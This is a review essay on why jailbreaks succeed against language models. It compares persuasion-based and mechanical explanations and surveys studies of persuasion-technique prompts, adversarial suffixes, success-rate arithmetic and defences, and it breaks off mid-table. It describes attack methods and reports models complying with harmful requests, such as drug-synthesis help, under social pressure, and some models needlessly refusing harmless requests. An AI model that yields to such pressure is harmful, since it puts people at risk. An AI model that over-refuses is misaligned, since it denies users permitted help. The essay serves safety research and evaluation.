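# Why jailbreaks work: persuasion, or the mechanics of the model?

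## Jailbreaks, persuasion and the rival explanations

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some ask the model to play a character who ignores the rules, and some put the request into a code or a rare language. Others add an unreadable string of characters produced by a computer search. Still others resemble ordinary human pressure, such as mentioning a famous expert or asking for something small before asking for something larger.

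Researchers who start from human-sounding prompts tend to explain jailbreaks as persuasion, while those who start from codes and unreadable strings tend to look at the position of words in the prompt, how the model's attention mechanism handles them, and what safety training left out. The question has some practical urgency. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that concern about jailbreaks grew in 2026 after the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to pull its then-latest models, Fable and Mythos, for fear that users could coax them into revealing security flaws in software.

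Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak. An attacker starts from a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The share of attempts that succeed is the compliance rate, which attack papers call the attack success rate. Researchers count successes differently, so a rate of 50% in one study may mean something quite different from 50% in another. Wei and colleagues ignored whether an answer was accurate. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, counted only answers that a GPT-4 grader gave the highest of five harm scores. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, separated partial from full compliance.

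### How a chat model reads a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

Inside the model each token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that changes as it passes through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the change at each layer as

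$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution from attention, and $f_i^l$ is the contribution from a feed-forward network that works on that position alone. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so in late layers it can reflect many earlier steps.

An attention head finds relevant information at other token positions and brings it to the current one, a function that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as retrieval. Every attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and in standard chat models they can retrieve information only from earlier positions. Attention is also the only route between positions, and Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) built their experiments in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* on this fact. If a prompt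 mentions an expert in its second line, that mention can affect the reply only because attention heads carry information from those tokens to later ones. This is true under any explanation of jailbreaks, so an experiment which finds that attention carries the effect of a persuasive phrase has not shown that the phrase failed to persuade.

Chat models, like other language models, continue a sequence of tokens, as explained in *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The user sees a conversation as a list of messages with roles such as "user" and "assistant". The software turns this list into one long sequence using a chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Each family of models expects its own format, as Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* explains. The last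 template tokens come between the user's final word and the reply. The model computes the first word of the reply from the hidden state at the last of these tokens, and many experiments on refusal examine the model at this position.

### How training teaches refusal

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, does not by itself produce a model that reliably declines harmful requests. Developers teach that afterwards. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. The developer mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts that have refusals as their answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

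$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token $y_t$ of the sample reply, given the prompt $x$ and the reply so far. A small dose goes a long way: with refusals as about 5% of the examples, models often respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

The formula rewards the model for refusing certain prompts, but it does not specify which feature of those prompts should trigger the refusal. The model could rely on the user's purpose, the topic, a few alarming words, or the plain style of most requests in the training examples. It scores well with any of these as long as they all occur together.

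Developers usually then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people or another model prefer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes how the company also trained its o1 model to reason about written safety policies before answering. In one published example, o1 decoded an encoded request, noted in its reasoning that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. OpenAI's o3, a later model in the same family, was still brittle. In a test reported in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), o3 fully answered one prompt asking for dangerous information but refused another that asked for the same information and signalled bad intent slightly more openly.

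Their remedy, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to judge the safety of the output rather than the prompt. The training reward is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores how helpful the reply is and $s$ scores how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. In a comparison that held the rest of the training constant, this method made replies safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious requests. It also makes jailbreaks harder to describe, because the model may now give a partial, general answer where an older one would have either refused or complied.

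In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three training methods to three open models and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how each model computes refusal. A mechanism that explains jailbreaks in one model may therefore be weak or absent in another.

### Persuasion and mere compliance

In everyday speech, persuading someone means getting them to do something, but social scientists usually define it more narrowly. Worthington's textbook chapter *What is Persuasion?* adopts the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the other person has some freedom to choose. Convincing a roommate that you need to borrow their textbook to pass an exam is persuasion, but simply taking the book is not. Threatening to evict them is a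 borderline case, because it leaves them so little freedom. Even when the persuader's goal is an action, they usually achieve it by changing what the other person thinks.

A user who writes a jailbreak is communicating intentionally, and sometimes succeeds. It is much less clear whether a model has the freedom and mental states that the definition of persuasion requires. To explain why jailbreaks work, one can ask more narrowly whether anything in the model that works like a belief, value or preference changes before the model complies.

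Social psychologists have a separate word, compliance, for influence that may not change a person's beliefs. Cialdini and Goldstein's *Social Influence* (2004) defines it as acquiescence to a request, with no mention of belief. Participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments followed an experimenter's orders to give what they thought were painful electric shocks, even though, as Cialdini and Goldstein note, their feelings and attitudes opposed those orders. Mere compliance means doing what is asked under social influence, as these participants did, without a change of belief.

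The psychologist Herbert Kelman showed how to tell such cases apart by experiment. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), he recalls a study from the early 1950s in which schoolchildren heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions and then wrote essays giving their views. One group had strong encouragement and an assured reward for agreeing with the speaker, and the other had much more freedom. The rewarded children agreed more in their essays, but on a separate questionnaire the freer children had changed their attitudes more.

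Kelman distinguished three processes of influence. In compliance, a person goes along to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and the new behaviour tends to appear only when the influencer can observe it. In identification, a person goes along to keep up a relationship that is part of who they are, and the behaviour appears when that relationship is in mind. The person's beliefs do change, but they still depend on outside support. In internalisation, a person accepts the influence because it fits their own values, and the behaviour appears whenever those values are relevant, whether or not anyone is watching.

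Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested this on Black college freshmen who heard one of four recorded interviews about school desegregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible, or none of these. The students then filled in one questionnaire under the speaker's surveillance, one with only a reminder of the speaker, and one with neither. As Kelman had predicted, the powerful speaker's influence showed only under surveillance, the attractive speaker's needed the reminder, and the credible speaker's needed neither.

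A compliance rate, like the children's essays, records only what was done on one occasion. The same rate could come from a changed assessment of the request or from no assessment at all. Kelman addressed this problem by measuring again under other conditions, and experiments on language models need some equivalent. Researchers can vary the prompt or read the model's hidden states. Testing whether the change lasts would not help, because a conversation ordinarily leaves the model's parameters as they were, and any change of "mind" lasts only while the persuasive text remains in the prompt.

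Many jailbreak studies take their cues from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who sorts influence techniques under seven principles:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have taken a position or a first step try to stay consistent with it.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to those they like, and praise and similarity encourage liking.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
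- Scarcity: people value a thing more when it is rare or about to run out.
- Social proof: people take what others like them do as a guide to what is appropriate.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as family.

Few of these principles depend on giving good reasons. Cialdini and Goldstein stress influence that is subtle, indirect and outside people's awareness. So researchers who study people would call much of the "persuasion" in jailbreak papers gaining compliance, which could work without changing anyone's beliefs.

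### Three explanations

The social explanation is that models respond to social influence much as people do. Meincke and colleagues call this tendency "parahuman", meaning that it mirrors human responses without implying human experience, and they describe the weakness as "sociological, not technical". In their experiments, prompts built on Cialdini's principles of persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. They do not know exactly why, but think training is the likely cause. Human writing is full of people deferring to experts, returning favours and keeping commitments, so a model trained to predict that writing learns these patterns too. Human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative, which strengthens the patterns.

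Zeng and colleagues, who drew up a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques, make a similar argument. They argue that earlier attackers treated models as algorithms or instruction followers and overlooked them as "human-like communicators". In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) also start from the fact that people wrote the training text, and add that models, like people, may differ in which principles of persuasion work on them.

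The claim that jailbreaks work by persuasion has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that the cues that shift human behaviour also shift the model's. The strong form is that the model's judgement of the request changes because of the reasons in the prompt or the social meaning of the cue. Meincke and colleagues' explanation, which is based on training, requires only the weak form. A model could learn that answers tend to follow when an expert asks, and could reproduce that pattern without weighing whether the expert's involvement makes the request acceptable. They also write that models lack understanding, and because the effect persists in reasoning models, they conclude that the susceptibility lies below explicit reasoning. The strong form is more plausible for some techniques than for others. A false claim about what the information is for would be a reason to answer if it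 were true, whereas a famous name often gives no reason.

The mechanical explanation is that jailbreaks succeed through position, attention and gaps in training, and that any persuasive meaning is incidental. The clearest evidence for it comes from adversarial suffixes, machine-optimised strings that attackers add to a request. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from these suffixes to the chat template tokens just before the reply, previously successful jailbreaks consistently failed. They also found that suffixes dominated the final template position at least one and a half times as strongly as other added text did, including a handwritten jailbreak. Because the suffixes contain no argument, their success shows that a model's refusal can fail without persuasion. It does not establish that a readable appeal to authority works by the same mechanism.

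Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to two problems with training. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and continue text fluently and its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover some inputs the model can otherwise handle, such as requests in code. On this view, an appeal to authority may work because it puts the request inside a story, or because it makes the request look unlike the examples used to train the model to refuse.

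Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, tested a remedy based on this idea. They trained models on harmful and harmless requests in the same "wrappers", such as role-play or translation, so that the model could not decide whether to refuse from the wrapper alone. On a Qwen model, one version of this training cut the average success rate of 15 unfamiliar kinds of attack from 48.3% to 16.8%. Refusals of tricky but harmless requests also fell, from 25.7% to 17.4%, so the model had not simply become more reluctant to answer. On Llama and Mistral models these needless refusals rose, so the gains there are harder to interpret. The training also taught the models to restate the underlying request before answering, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, if retraining helps a model look past how a request is presented, the model probably relied on presentation before.

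According to the levels explanation, the other two can both be true. It borrows from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with birds. Aerodynamics defines the problem of flight, flapping and soaring are ways of solving it, and muscles, bones and feathers carry out those movements. An explanation at one of these levels doesn't rule out an explanation at another. Marr's own example was the cash register, whose task one can describe by the rules of arithmetic without opening the machine.

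Ku and colleagues apply the same scheme to language models. GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. That explanation appeals to what training rewarded, without describing the circuits involved. Meincke and colleagues' explanation, based on deference in human writing, has the same gap, which a description of attention heads could fill. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a possible mechanism from another task, multiple-choice questions of fact, where misleading passages changed a model's answers by rerouting a few attention heads in its middle layers.

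The scheme is less tidy in practice. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds a distinction between studying how a model learns and studying the trained model. The mechanical explanation involves both, since gaps in training arise while the model is learning and attention is part of how the trained model works.

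Persuasion and mechanics can describe the same jailbreak at different levels, but researchers have to show case by case that both descriptions are true. Suppose a model complies with a prompt that cites an expert. If the components that cause compliance respond to the expert's standing, then "the model deferred to authority" is a higher-level description of what they do. If they respond equally to any sentence of the same length in the same place, that description is false.

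### Where the predictions differ

Four changes to an experiment can separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Wording changes, meaning stays | The cue moves | The argument goes, the rest stays | Internal harm signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, weak form | Effect survives if the cue is still recognisable | Little change | Effect survives if a bare social cue remains | No firm prediction |
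| Social, strong form | Effect survives | Little change, unless order alters the sense | Effect disappears if the argument did the persuading | Assessment of the request shifts before compliance |
| Mechanical | Effect may rise or collapse | Effect depends on position | Effect survives if length, format and position stay | Signal persists while refusal fails, or fades as attention leaves the request |
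| Levels | Effect survives, through the same components | The same components still respond to the cue | Their response and compliance fall together | A causal path links the cue to the signal or to refusal |

Each test is harder to run than it looks in the table. Moving a cue sometimes changes its meaning. For example, a commitment has to come before the request that exploits it. Deleting an argument also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of every later token, so the comparison needs a matched control, a prompt that differs from the test prompt only in the feature under study. But a replacement sentence of the same length and tone may carry a social meaning of its own.

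Readings of a model's internal states are the closest counterpart to Kelman's second questionnaire. Researchers look for directions in hidden-state space that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or refused requests from answered ones, and check whether a jailbreak moves the model along them. If the harm signal stays high and the model answers anyway, the model may merely be complying, as Milgram's participants did, but a purely mechanical failure of refusal would look the same. A high signal is compatible even with the strong form of the persuasion explanation, since a person can be persuaded that a harmful act is justified. A falling signal is ambiguous too, because either a good argument or a meaningless suffix that draws attention away from the request could lower it. To choose between these possibilities, researchers have to change the internal values as well as read them. One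 way is activation patching, in which they copy values from one run of a model into another and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

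## Studies that sort jailbreak prompts by persuasion technique

The most direct way to look for persuasion in jailbreaks is to write prompts that use known persuasion techniques and count how often each one works. Zeng and colleagues started this line of research in 2024, and several later studies borrow their list of techniques. They drew its 40 techniques from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing, and grouped them under 13 broad strategies. Some techniques involve giving reasons, such as logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion. Others, such as authority endorsement, rely on who approves of the request. The list also includes threats, lies and other methods that harm the person being persuaded. Each entry has a definition and an example of someone trying to get a smoker to quit.

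### The 2024 experiments

Zeng and colleagues needed far more prompts than they could write by hand, so they trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a named technique. Their training examples were 120 rewrites of a single harmful request, three for each technique. They then took 42 new requests, three from each of 14 risk categories, and generated 20 versions of each request for each technique. By their own check, 92.9% of the resulting 33,600 prompts applied the intended technique accurately.

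GPT-3.5 had blocked the requests in their plain form, but rewritten requests got through in all 14 categories. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the best techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did poorly. Logical appeal worked much better on requests for unlicensed legal work than on requests about political campaigning, and appeals to negative emotion showed the reverse pattern.

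The numbers people usually quote come from the second experiment. Zeng and colleagues retrained their rewriting model on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the first experiment, then tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For each request, they tried the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until the grader reported a success or they had gone through all 40 ten times. At least 92% of the requests succeeded on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a comparison limited to three passes through the techniques, the rates were 68%, 86% and 88% on these models, and 0% on both Claude 1 and Claude 2.

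Developers have long since replaced all five models, so these rates are weak evidence of how easily a current model would comply. The Claude models had also learned from human writing, yet their rates were zero, so learning from human writing cannot be enough to make a model comply with these prompts. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may have resisted because of Anthropic's later training, which used feedback from an AI. The other attacks they tried on the Claude models succeeded at most 4% of the time, so the resistance was not specific to persuasion.

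### What else changed in the prompts

Zeng and colleagues compared their persuasive prompts with the bare request. The two differ in length, tone, vocabulary and amount of background, as well as in persuasion technique. The experiment had no matched control, such as a rewording of the same length with no persuasive content, so it cannot separate the effect of the technique from the effects of the other differences. Later experiments try to fix this by changing one cue at a time.

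Rewriting can also change what the prompt asks for. Zeng and colleagues produced sample rewrites by instructing GPT-4 to make each request sound "more reasonable, realistic" while keeping its intent, but GPT-4 did not always keep it. It once turned a request about self-harm into a question about coping with difficult feelings, and such failures were one reason they trained a separate rewriting model. Milder changes are harder to catch. For example, one of the published jailbreaks counted as a success asks only for a high-level description of a dangerous topic.

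Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, showed how much such a change can matter. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that current models had refused at least some of the time, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic, with no social pressure added. The models then answered 263 of the 265 on all four tries. These requests came from the milder end of the benchmarks, so the result may not carry over to the most dangerous ones. Zeng and colleagues were partly protected from this problem because their grader compared each reply with the original request and they counted only the highest harm score. A vague answer to a softened question would usually have failed that test, but a fully detailed one might have passed.

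Another difficulty is that studies can classify the same claim differently. In two of Zeng and colleagues' published samples of logical appeal, the user claims to want the information for academic purposes. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), which reuses six of the 40 techniques, would count such a claim as misrepresentation, defined as presenting a request as benign, creative or academic to "conceal or soften its true intent". *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts academic framing in the same family as role-play, separate from persuasion.

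Jailbreak prompts written by models often combine these techniques. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), attacking models used flattery and rapport in about 85% of cases, an educational or research setting in 69%, a hypothetical situation in 66% and dense technical jargon in 44%. A prompt that includes flattery may therefore work entirely because of its other elements.

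Retraining on earlier successes makes this worse. The 230 successful prompts used many techniques, but they also shared whatever else had helped them succeed, and the rewriting model could learn that as easily as the techniques. By the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues were partly selecting for prompts that worked for any reason. They did not test whether people would find the prompts persuasive, and they list this as a question for later research.

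Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, come closer to the missing comparison. They tested persuasive prompts alongside a method in which the target model rephrases the request over several rounds, without a list of persuasion techniques. They used 50 AdvBench requests on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, and scored the replies in three ways. A keyword check counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences judged the replies. A larger Qwen3 model checked for refusal and rated how specific and convincing the answer was. The success rates, averaged over the three target models, were as follows.

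| Prompt | Keyword check | Trained classifier | Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Repeated rephrasing | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Persuasion scores much higher than rephrasing with the Qwen3 grader, but lower with the other two. One reason to prefer the Qwen3 grader is that it follows the scoring instructions of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which found that earlier automated graders greatly overstated success compared with human judges, partly because jailbroken models often give poor answers. But the same Qwen3 model also wrote the persuasive prompts, and the two methods got different numbers of tries. The table is modest evidence that persuasive rewriting adds something beyond rephrasing.

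### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Ten passes through 40 techniques make 400 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is $0.99^{400}$, or about 0.018, so at least one succeeds about 98% of the time. Three passes make 120 attempts, and the same calculation gives 70%, close to the 68% on Llama-2. An attack that works 1% of the time could therefore produce success rates like those Zeng and colleagues reported.

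Real attempts are not independent, because prompts for the same request resemble each other and some requests are much harder than others. If half the requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do, the average is still 1% per attempt, but the success rate after 400 attempts is about 50% rather than 98%. So nobody can calculate the success rate per attempt from the reported 92%.

Repeated attempts don't explain the whole effect either. In the first experiment, which counted every prompt separately, the best techniques worked more than 60% of the time in some categories. Repetition also helps only when a single attempt has some chance of working. All 6,000 attempts against each Claude model failed, with 120 attempts for each of 50 requests.

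In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken mismatched success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things. A fair test of persuasion would give the bare request as many tries as the persuasive prompts get.

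Nguyen and colleagues ran half of this test by sending each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, unchanged, at their software's default level of randomness. When they had sent each request only once, none had succeeded. After a hundred tries, 50% had succeeded at least once according to the Qwen3 grader, about 42% according to an informal reading by hand, and 100% according to the keyword check. Zeng and colleagues reached 68% on the same 50 requests with 120 persuasive attempts. The graders and settings differed, so the gap between 50% and 68% does not measure the effect of persuasion. Still, a large part of the 68% might have come from asking many times.

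Mondal and colleagues sent each prompt only once, which avoided the problem. They used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 300 harmful questions with six techniques, translated the results into four Indian languages, and tested five open models. Average success ranged from 57% for confirmation bias, which invites the model to agree with something the user already believes, to 71% for authority endorsement. For three of the models, they also measured the gain over plain requests in the same languages, which was 39.1 percentage points on Qwen3, 31.6 on Gemma 3 and 11.0 on Llama 3.1, which already answered many of the plain requests. So persuasive rewrites can raise compliance on a single attempt, in models newer than those of 2024. But this study also compares the rewrites with plain requests, so it has the same gap as the original comparison.

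### Changing the form of a persuasive prompt

Zeng and colleagues also tested defences against their own attack, and two of these happen to test whether the attack depends on a prompt's meaning or its surface form. In the first, ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before the target model saw it. In the second, called retokenisation, they split words into unusual pieces, so the model received the same text as a different sequence of tokens. Both should preserve most of the meaning.

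| Model | Original prompts | Paraphrased | Retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 92% | 34% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 60% | 76% |

The results depend on the model and lie between what the two explanations predict. Both changes should have made little difference if the prompts worked only through their meaning, and should have stopped them from working if they relied only on an exact sequence of tokens. On GPT-4, the prompts kept more than four-fifths of their original success after a complete change in how the text was split, which is hard to reconcile with a trick that depends on particular tokens. On Llama-2, the same change removed about three-quarters of their original success.

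The Llama-2 result looks like good evidence that surface form matters, but Llama-2 was a small model and may have found the broken-up text hard to understand. The drop would then be compatible with both persuasion and the mechanical explanation, because a model that cannot follow a prompt can neither be persuaded by its argument nor give a harmful answer to its request. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how well Llama-2 answered harmless questions broken up in the same way.

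Zeng and colleagues ran a general test of helpfulness on GPT-4 only. Retokenisation lowered its score slightly, from 8.97 to 8.75. GPT-4 evidently still understood the text, yet the attack's success rate fell by 16 percentage points, so some of the effect may have depended on the prompts' form even with GPT-4. Paraphrasing by ChatGPT lowered the helpfulness score more, to 7.99, which suggests that the paraphrases often lost or changed something. ChatGPT also had safety training and may have toned down some harmful prompts as it reworded them.

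Chance could also account for part of the drop. Zeng and colleagues applied the defences to prompts from their earlier attack, but do not report how often the same prompts succeeded when sent again unaltered. A prompt that got through once in hundreds of tries might well fail the second time even with no defence.

Two other defences targeted persuasion directly. One was a model trained to reduce a prompt to its core question, which cut attack success on GPT-4 from 92% to 2%. Any explanation of jailbreaks predicts this, because the summary is nearly the bare request, and models refuse bare requests. The other was an added instruction telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. On GPT-3.5, this cut the success of persuasive prompts from 94% to 12%. It also cut the success of adversarial suffixes from 86% to 0%, which Zeng and colleagues took as a hint that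 even these unreadable strings may work by persuading the model. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the model more cautious about everything. Zeng and colleagues did not compare it with an instruction that urged caution without mentioning persuasion.

### Does each model have a persuasive fingerprint?

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues used Cialdini's seven principles instead of the 40 techniques. They had a model without safety training rewrite each of 520 AdvBench requests seven ways, once for each principle, and sent the rewrites to six open models. They counted a request as a success if any of its seven versions worked, but the bare request got only one try. The last column of the table below uses the formula from the previous section to show the success rate for seven independent tries if each succeeded as often as the bare request.

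| Model | Bare request, one try | Any of seven persuasive versions | Seven tries at the bare rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% |

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report gains of about 56% to 97%, measured as the increase divided by the final rate. In percentage points, the gains range from 26 on Llama 3 to 52 on Vicuna.

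The formula gives the highest success rate that seven tries of the bare request could reach, because differences in difficulty between requests only lower the result. Repeated tries could in principle explain all of the persuasive versions' success on Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but not on the other three models. On Phi-4, the persuasive versions succeeded at more than five times the rate the formula gives. Something in the rewriting raised compliance on Phi-4, though these prompts also lack a neutral rewording that could show whether persuasion was the cause.

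Llama 3's numbers need special caution. One in five bare requests counted as a success, but replies to bare requests averaged only 0.019 on a separate 0-to-1 scale of harmful information. The successes must therefore have averaged below 0.1, so most of them contained almost nothing useful.

A model's "fingerprint" is the ranking of the seven principles by how well they worked on it. Scarcity came first on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority on Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity came last on every model except Llama 3, where authority was last. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues compare these differences to those between human personalities.

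This comparison makes the social explanation hard to test, because a stable ranking would suggest that models had absorbed a common human pattern, but an unstable one now counts as a sign of individual character. Models learn from much of the same text, which allows a clearer prediction. If the susceptibility comes from that text, their rankings should at least overlap, and closely related models should agree most. There is some overlap. Vicuna, which its developers built from a Llama model, ranks the first four principles exactly as Llama 2 does. Mondal and colleagues found confirmation bias in last place on all five of their models, while the top technique varied. The weakest techniques seem more consistent than the strongest, and the differences at the top can be tiny. On Llama 3.1, authority endorsement scored 74.00% and logical appeal 73.92%.

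Rankings also depend on how researchers turn a technique into a prompt. In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request, gets refused, and then makes a smaller one. As Jordan points out, Zeng and colleagues wrote this as a single message with no actual refusal, and it ranked near the bottom. Jordan ran the full sequence but asked for critical opinions about institutions rather than dangerous content. Compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5 and fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rank for door-in-the-face may therefore reflect how the prompts were written more than how well the technique works.

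Persuasion techniques have no fixed ranking among people either. Door-in-the-face has a small average effect that depends on the situation, and it works better for good causes, for example. Models with a human-like susceptibility need not show the same ranking everywhere, but their susceptibility should grow and shrink under the same conditions as people's. By this test Jordan's results are mixed. On all nine models, the smaller request worked better after the model refused a larger version of it than after the model refused an unrelated request, which fits the human pattern. But a good cause made no apparent difference, and the kind of output the user wanted mattered a great deal.

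### Readable text against optimised strings

The best evidence for the social explanation in these studies is that readable, socially meaningful text often worked where optimised strings did not. In Zeng and colleagues' three-pass comparison, persuasive prompts had success rates of 68% on Llama-2 and 88% on GPT-4. Adversarial suffixes had rates of 16% and 0%, even though they had been optimised using Llama-2. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also found that persuasive prompts outperformed suffixes on all six models they tested. On Phi-4, for example, persuasive prompts succeeded 29.4% of the time and suffixes 1.4%. If any added text could distract a model from refusing, there would be no obvious reason for readable text to work so much better.

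Part of the gap has other causes. The suffixes were found by searching on open models and then tried on GPT-4, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that developers had already strengthened their models against such strings. They also argue that better understanding makes a model easier to persuade, since their prompts worked sooner on GPT-4 than on the weaker GPT-3.5. After three passes, however, the two models' results differed by one request out of 50.

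In PAIR, a model revises a readable prompt after each failure, without working through a list of persuasion principles. PAIR beat the persuasive prompts of Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues on five of the six models, by 86% to 30% on Gemma 3 and 67% to 29% on Phi-4. These revisions give PAIR a large advantage, and its prompts may also contain persuasion. But its success means that the advantage of readable prompts over strings is not enough, by itself, to credit Cialdini's principles.

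A study of jailbreaks written by hand had similar results. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack a small Italian model, then labelled the techniques in 1,364 conversations. Attacks succeeded in 14.4% of the conversations that used persuasion, 15.1% of those that used role-play or fiction, 13.1% of those that tried to overload or distract the model, and 6.4% of those with no technique. These rates are rough, because most conversations had several labels and only seven of the attacks without a technique succeeded, but they don't suggest that persuasion works better than the other techniques.

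Logical appeal perhaps deserves the most attention. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also tested it on its own, as a rival method. It did better than all seven of Cialdini's principles together on four of their six models, and came within four percentage points on the other two. It was also among the best techniques in the studies by Zeng and colleagues and by Mondal and colleagues. Because it offers the model a reason to answer, it is a natural candidate for the strong form of the persuasion explanation. But its published samples also make the request sound academic and harmless, which could also explain why it works. Success rates cannot separate these two explanations, so researchers have to look inside the model to see whether it still represents the request as harmful when such a prompt succeeds.

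## Experiments that change one persuasive cue at a time

Meincke and colleagues tried to add the matched controls that the studies of persuasion techniques lacked. They wrote pairs of prompts that make the same request with similar length, tone and context, but only one prompt in each pair uses the persuasion principle being tested. If the two prompts don't differ in any other way that matters, any extra compliance should come from the principle.

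### The 2026 study of three reasoning models

Meincke and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before replying. Every conversation included a request for help making a regulated substance. The researchers chose the substances from US government lists of controlled drugs and precursors, which they grouped by pharmacological category. They ran a pilot on every candidate, then drew one substance from each of six categories, excluding any that the models always refused or always helped with.

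Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt make 252 combinations. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in all.

Newer models often hedge, so the researchers graded replies on three levels instead of yes or no. A refusal counted as no compliance, a reply that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities as partial compliance, and a substantive method with specific figures as full compliance. A language model did the grading, and on a random sample of 70 conversations its grades had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two human raters (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). That is enough agreement for comparing averages over thousands of replies, though some individual grades will be wrong. The scale measures how specific an answer is, not whether its chemistry is correct.

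Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Both figures include partial compliance, so some of the increase may be refusals that became partial answers. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changes | Control | Persuasive | Lift in points |
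|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
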